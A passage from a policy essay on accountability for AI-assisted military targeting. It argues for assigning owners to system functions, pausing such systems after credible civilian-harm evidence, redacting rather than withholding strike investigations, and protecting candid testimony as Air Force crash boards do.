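Leaving a function unassigned must also have consequences for the person who could have assigned it. The most direct rule would suspend a system's authorisation for targeting while any listed function has no owner. A commander who kept using the system anyway would own that function until she found another owner. Under such a rule, the steering committee could hardly have gone more than two years without deciding who was in charge. Commanders could evade the rule by listing any available captain as the owner of every unassigned function, so inspectors would have to interview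 a sample of owners and check whether they have the required authority, information and time.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a further consequence, borrowed from software companies that halt new releases when a service fails too often. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system would be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The government would also have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson notes that a House bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, but the bill would not require such a pause.

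The proposal is hard to apply to a platform that supports almost a whole campaign, since suspending it could leave soldiers without information they need to defend themselves. The difficulty depends largely on how narrowly one defines "comparable missions". After Minab, for example, a force could have suspended planned attacks on fixed sites with overdue records and continued to use the software against moving missile launchers. An enemy might also invent civilian deaths to trigger a pause, so an independent body would have to decide quickly what counts as credible evidence.

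### Secrecy and candour

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy could learn from a full log what American satellites can see, which calls the United States can intercept and what behaviour raises a person's score. Fighters who knew that regularly changing phone numbers made them suspects would stop doing it. Publishing the names of junior analysts could put them and their families in danger. These reasons are stronger when a war may resume, and in November Trump was considering new strikes on Iran.

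Security concerns justify redacting a report more than they justify withholding it. The United States published much of the Kunduz investigation while its forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. The public needs to know that headquarters had the list of protected sites and failed to notice that the target was on it, but not how the gunship's sensors work. A register makes it easier to separate what can be published from what should stay secret. The published report can identify the function that failed and the rank of the person responsible for it, and a classified annex can give that person's name to investigators and legislators. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them, according to a report carried by The Straits Times.

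In the Minab case, secrecy may also have made further mistakes more likely. Cohen's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used that information. Telling American targeting officers about a fault in their database does not help an enemy.

The military's case for letting people speak candidly without punishment is harder to answer. An analyst who expects a reprimand will say as little as she can, and her colleagues will learn to keep their doubts out of writing. If she can speak safely, she may admit that nobody on her shift reads the alerts, and that admission would do more to protect future civilians than punishing her would. The US Air Force already takes this approach after crashes. A safety board promises witnesses that the service won't use what they say to discipline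 them, while a separate board collects its own evidence for legal and disciplinary purposes and usually publishes its report.

The same arrangement could work for strikes, and good records would make it fairer. If disciplinary investigators had logs of what each person saw and did, they would depend less on confessions. The protection would cover an analyst who missed something in a three-minute review and reported the mistake, but not someone who deleted a warning, lied to the inquiry or knowingly bypassed a required check, since the evidence against that person would come from the logs. Senior officers need the protection less than analysts do, because they choose the conditions in which others make mistakes.

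An institution must still explain its actions even if it excuses people from punishment. Al-Rawi's family received a letter that did not mention the circumstances of the strike. Without punishing anyone, the military could have told them why it hit that car, whether software had helped to choose it and what it had changed since, though it would first have had to establish these facts.
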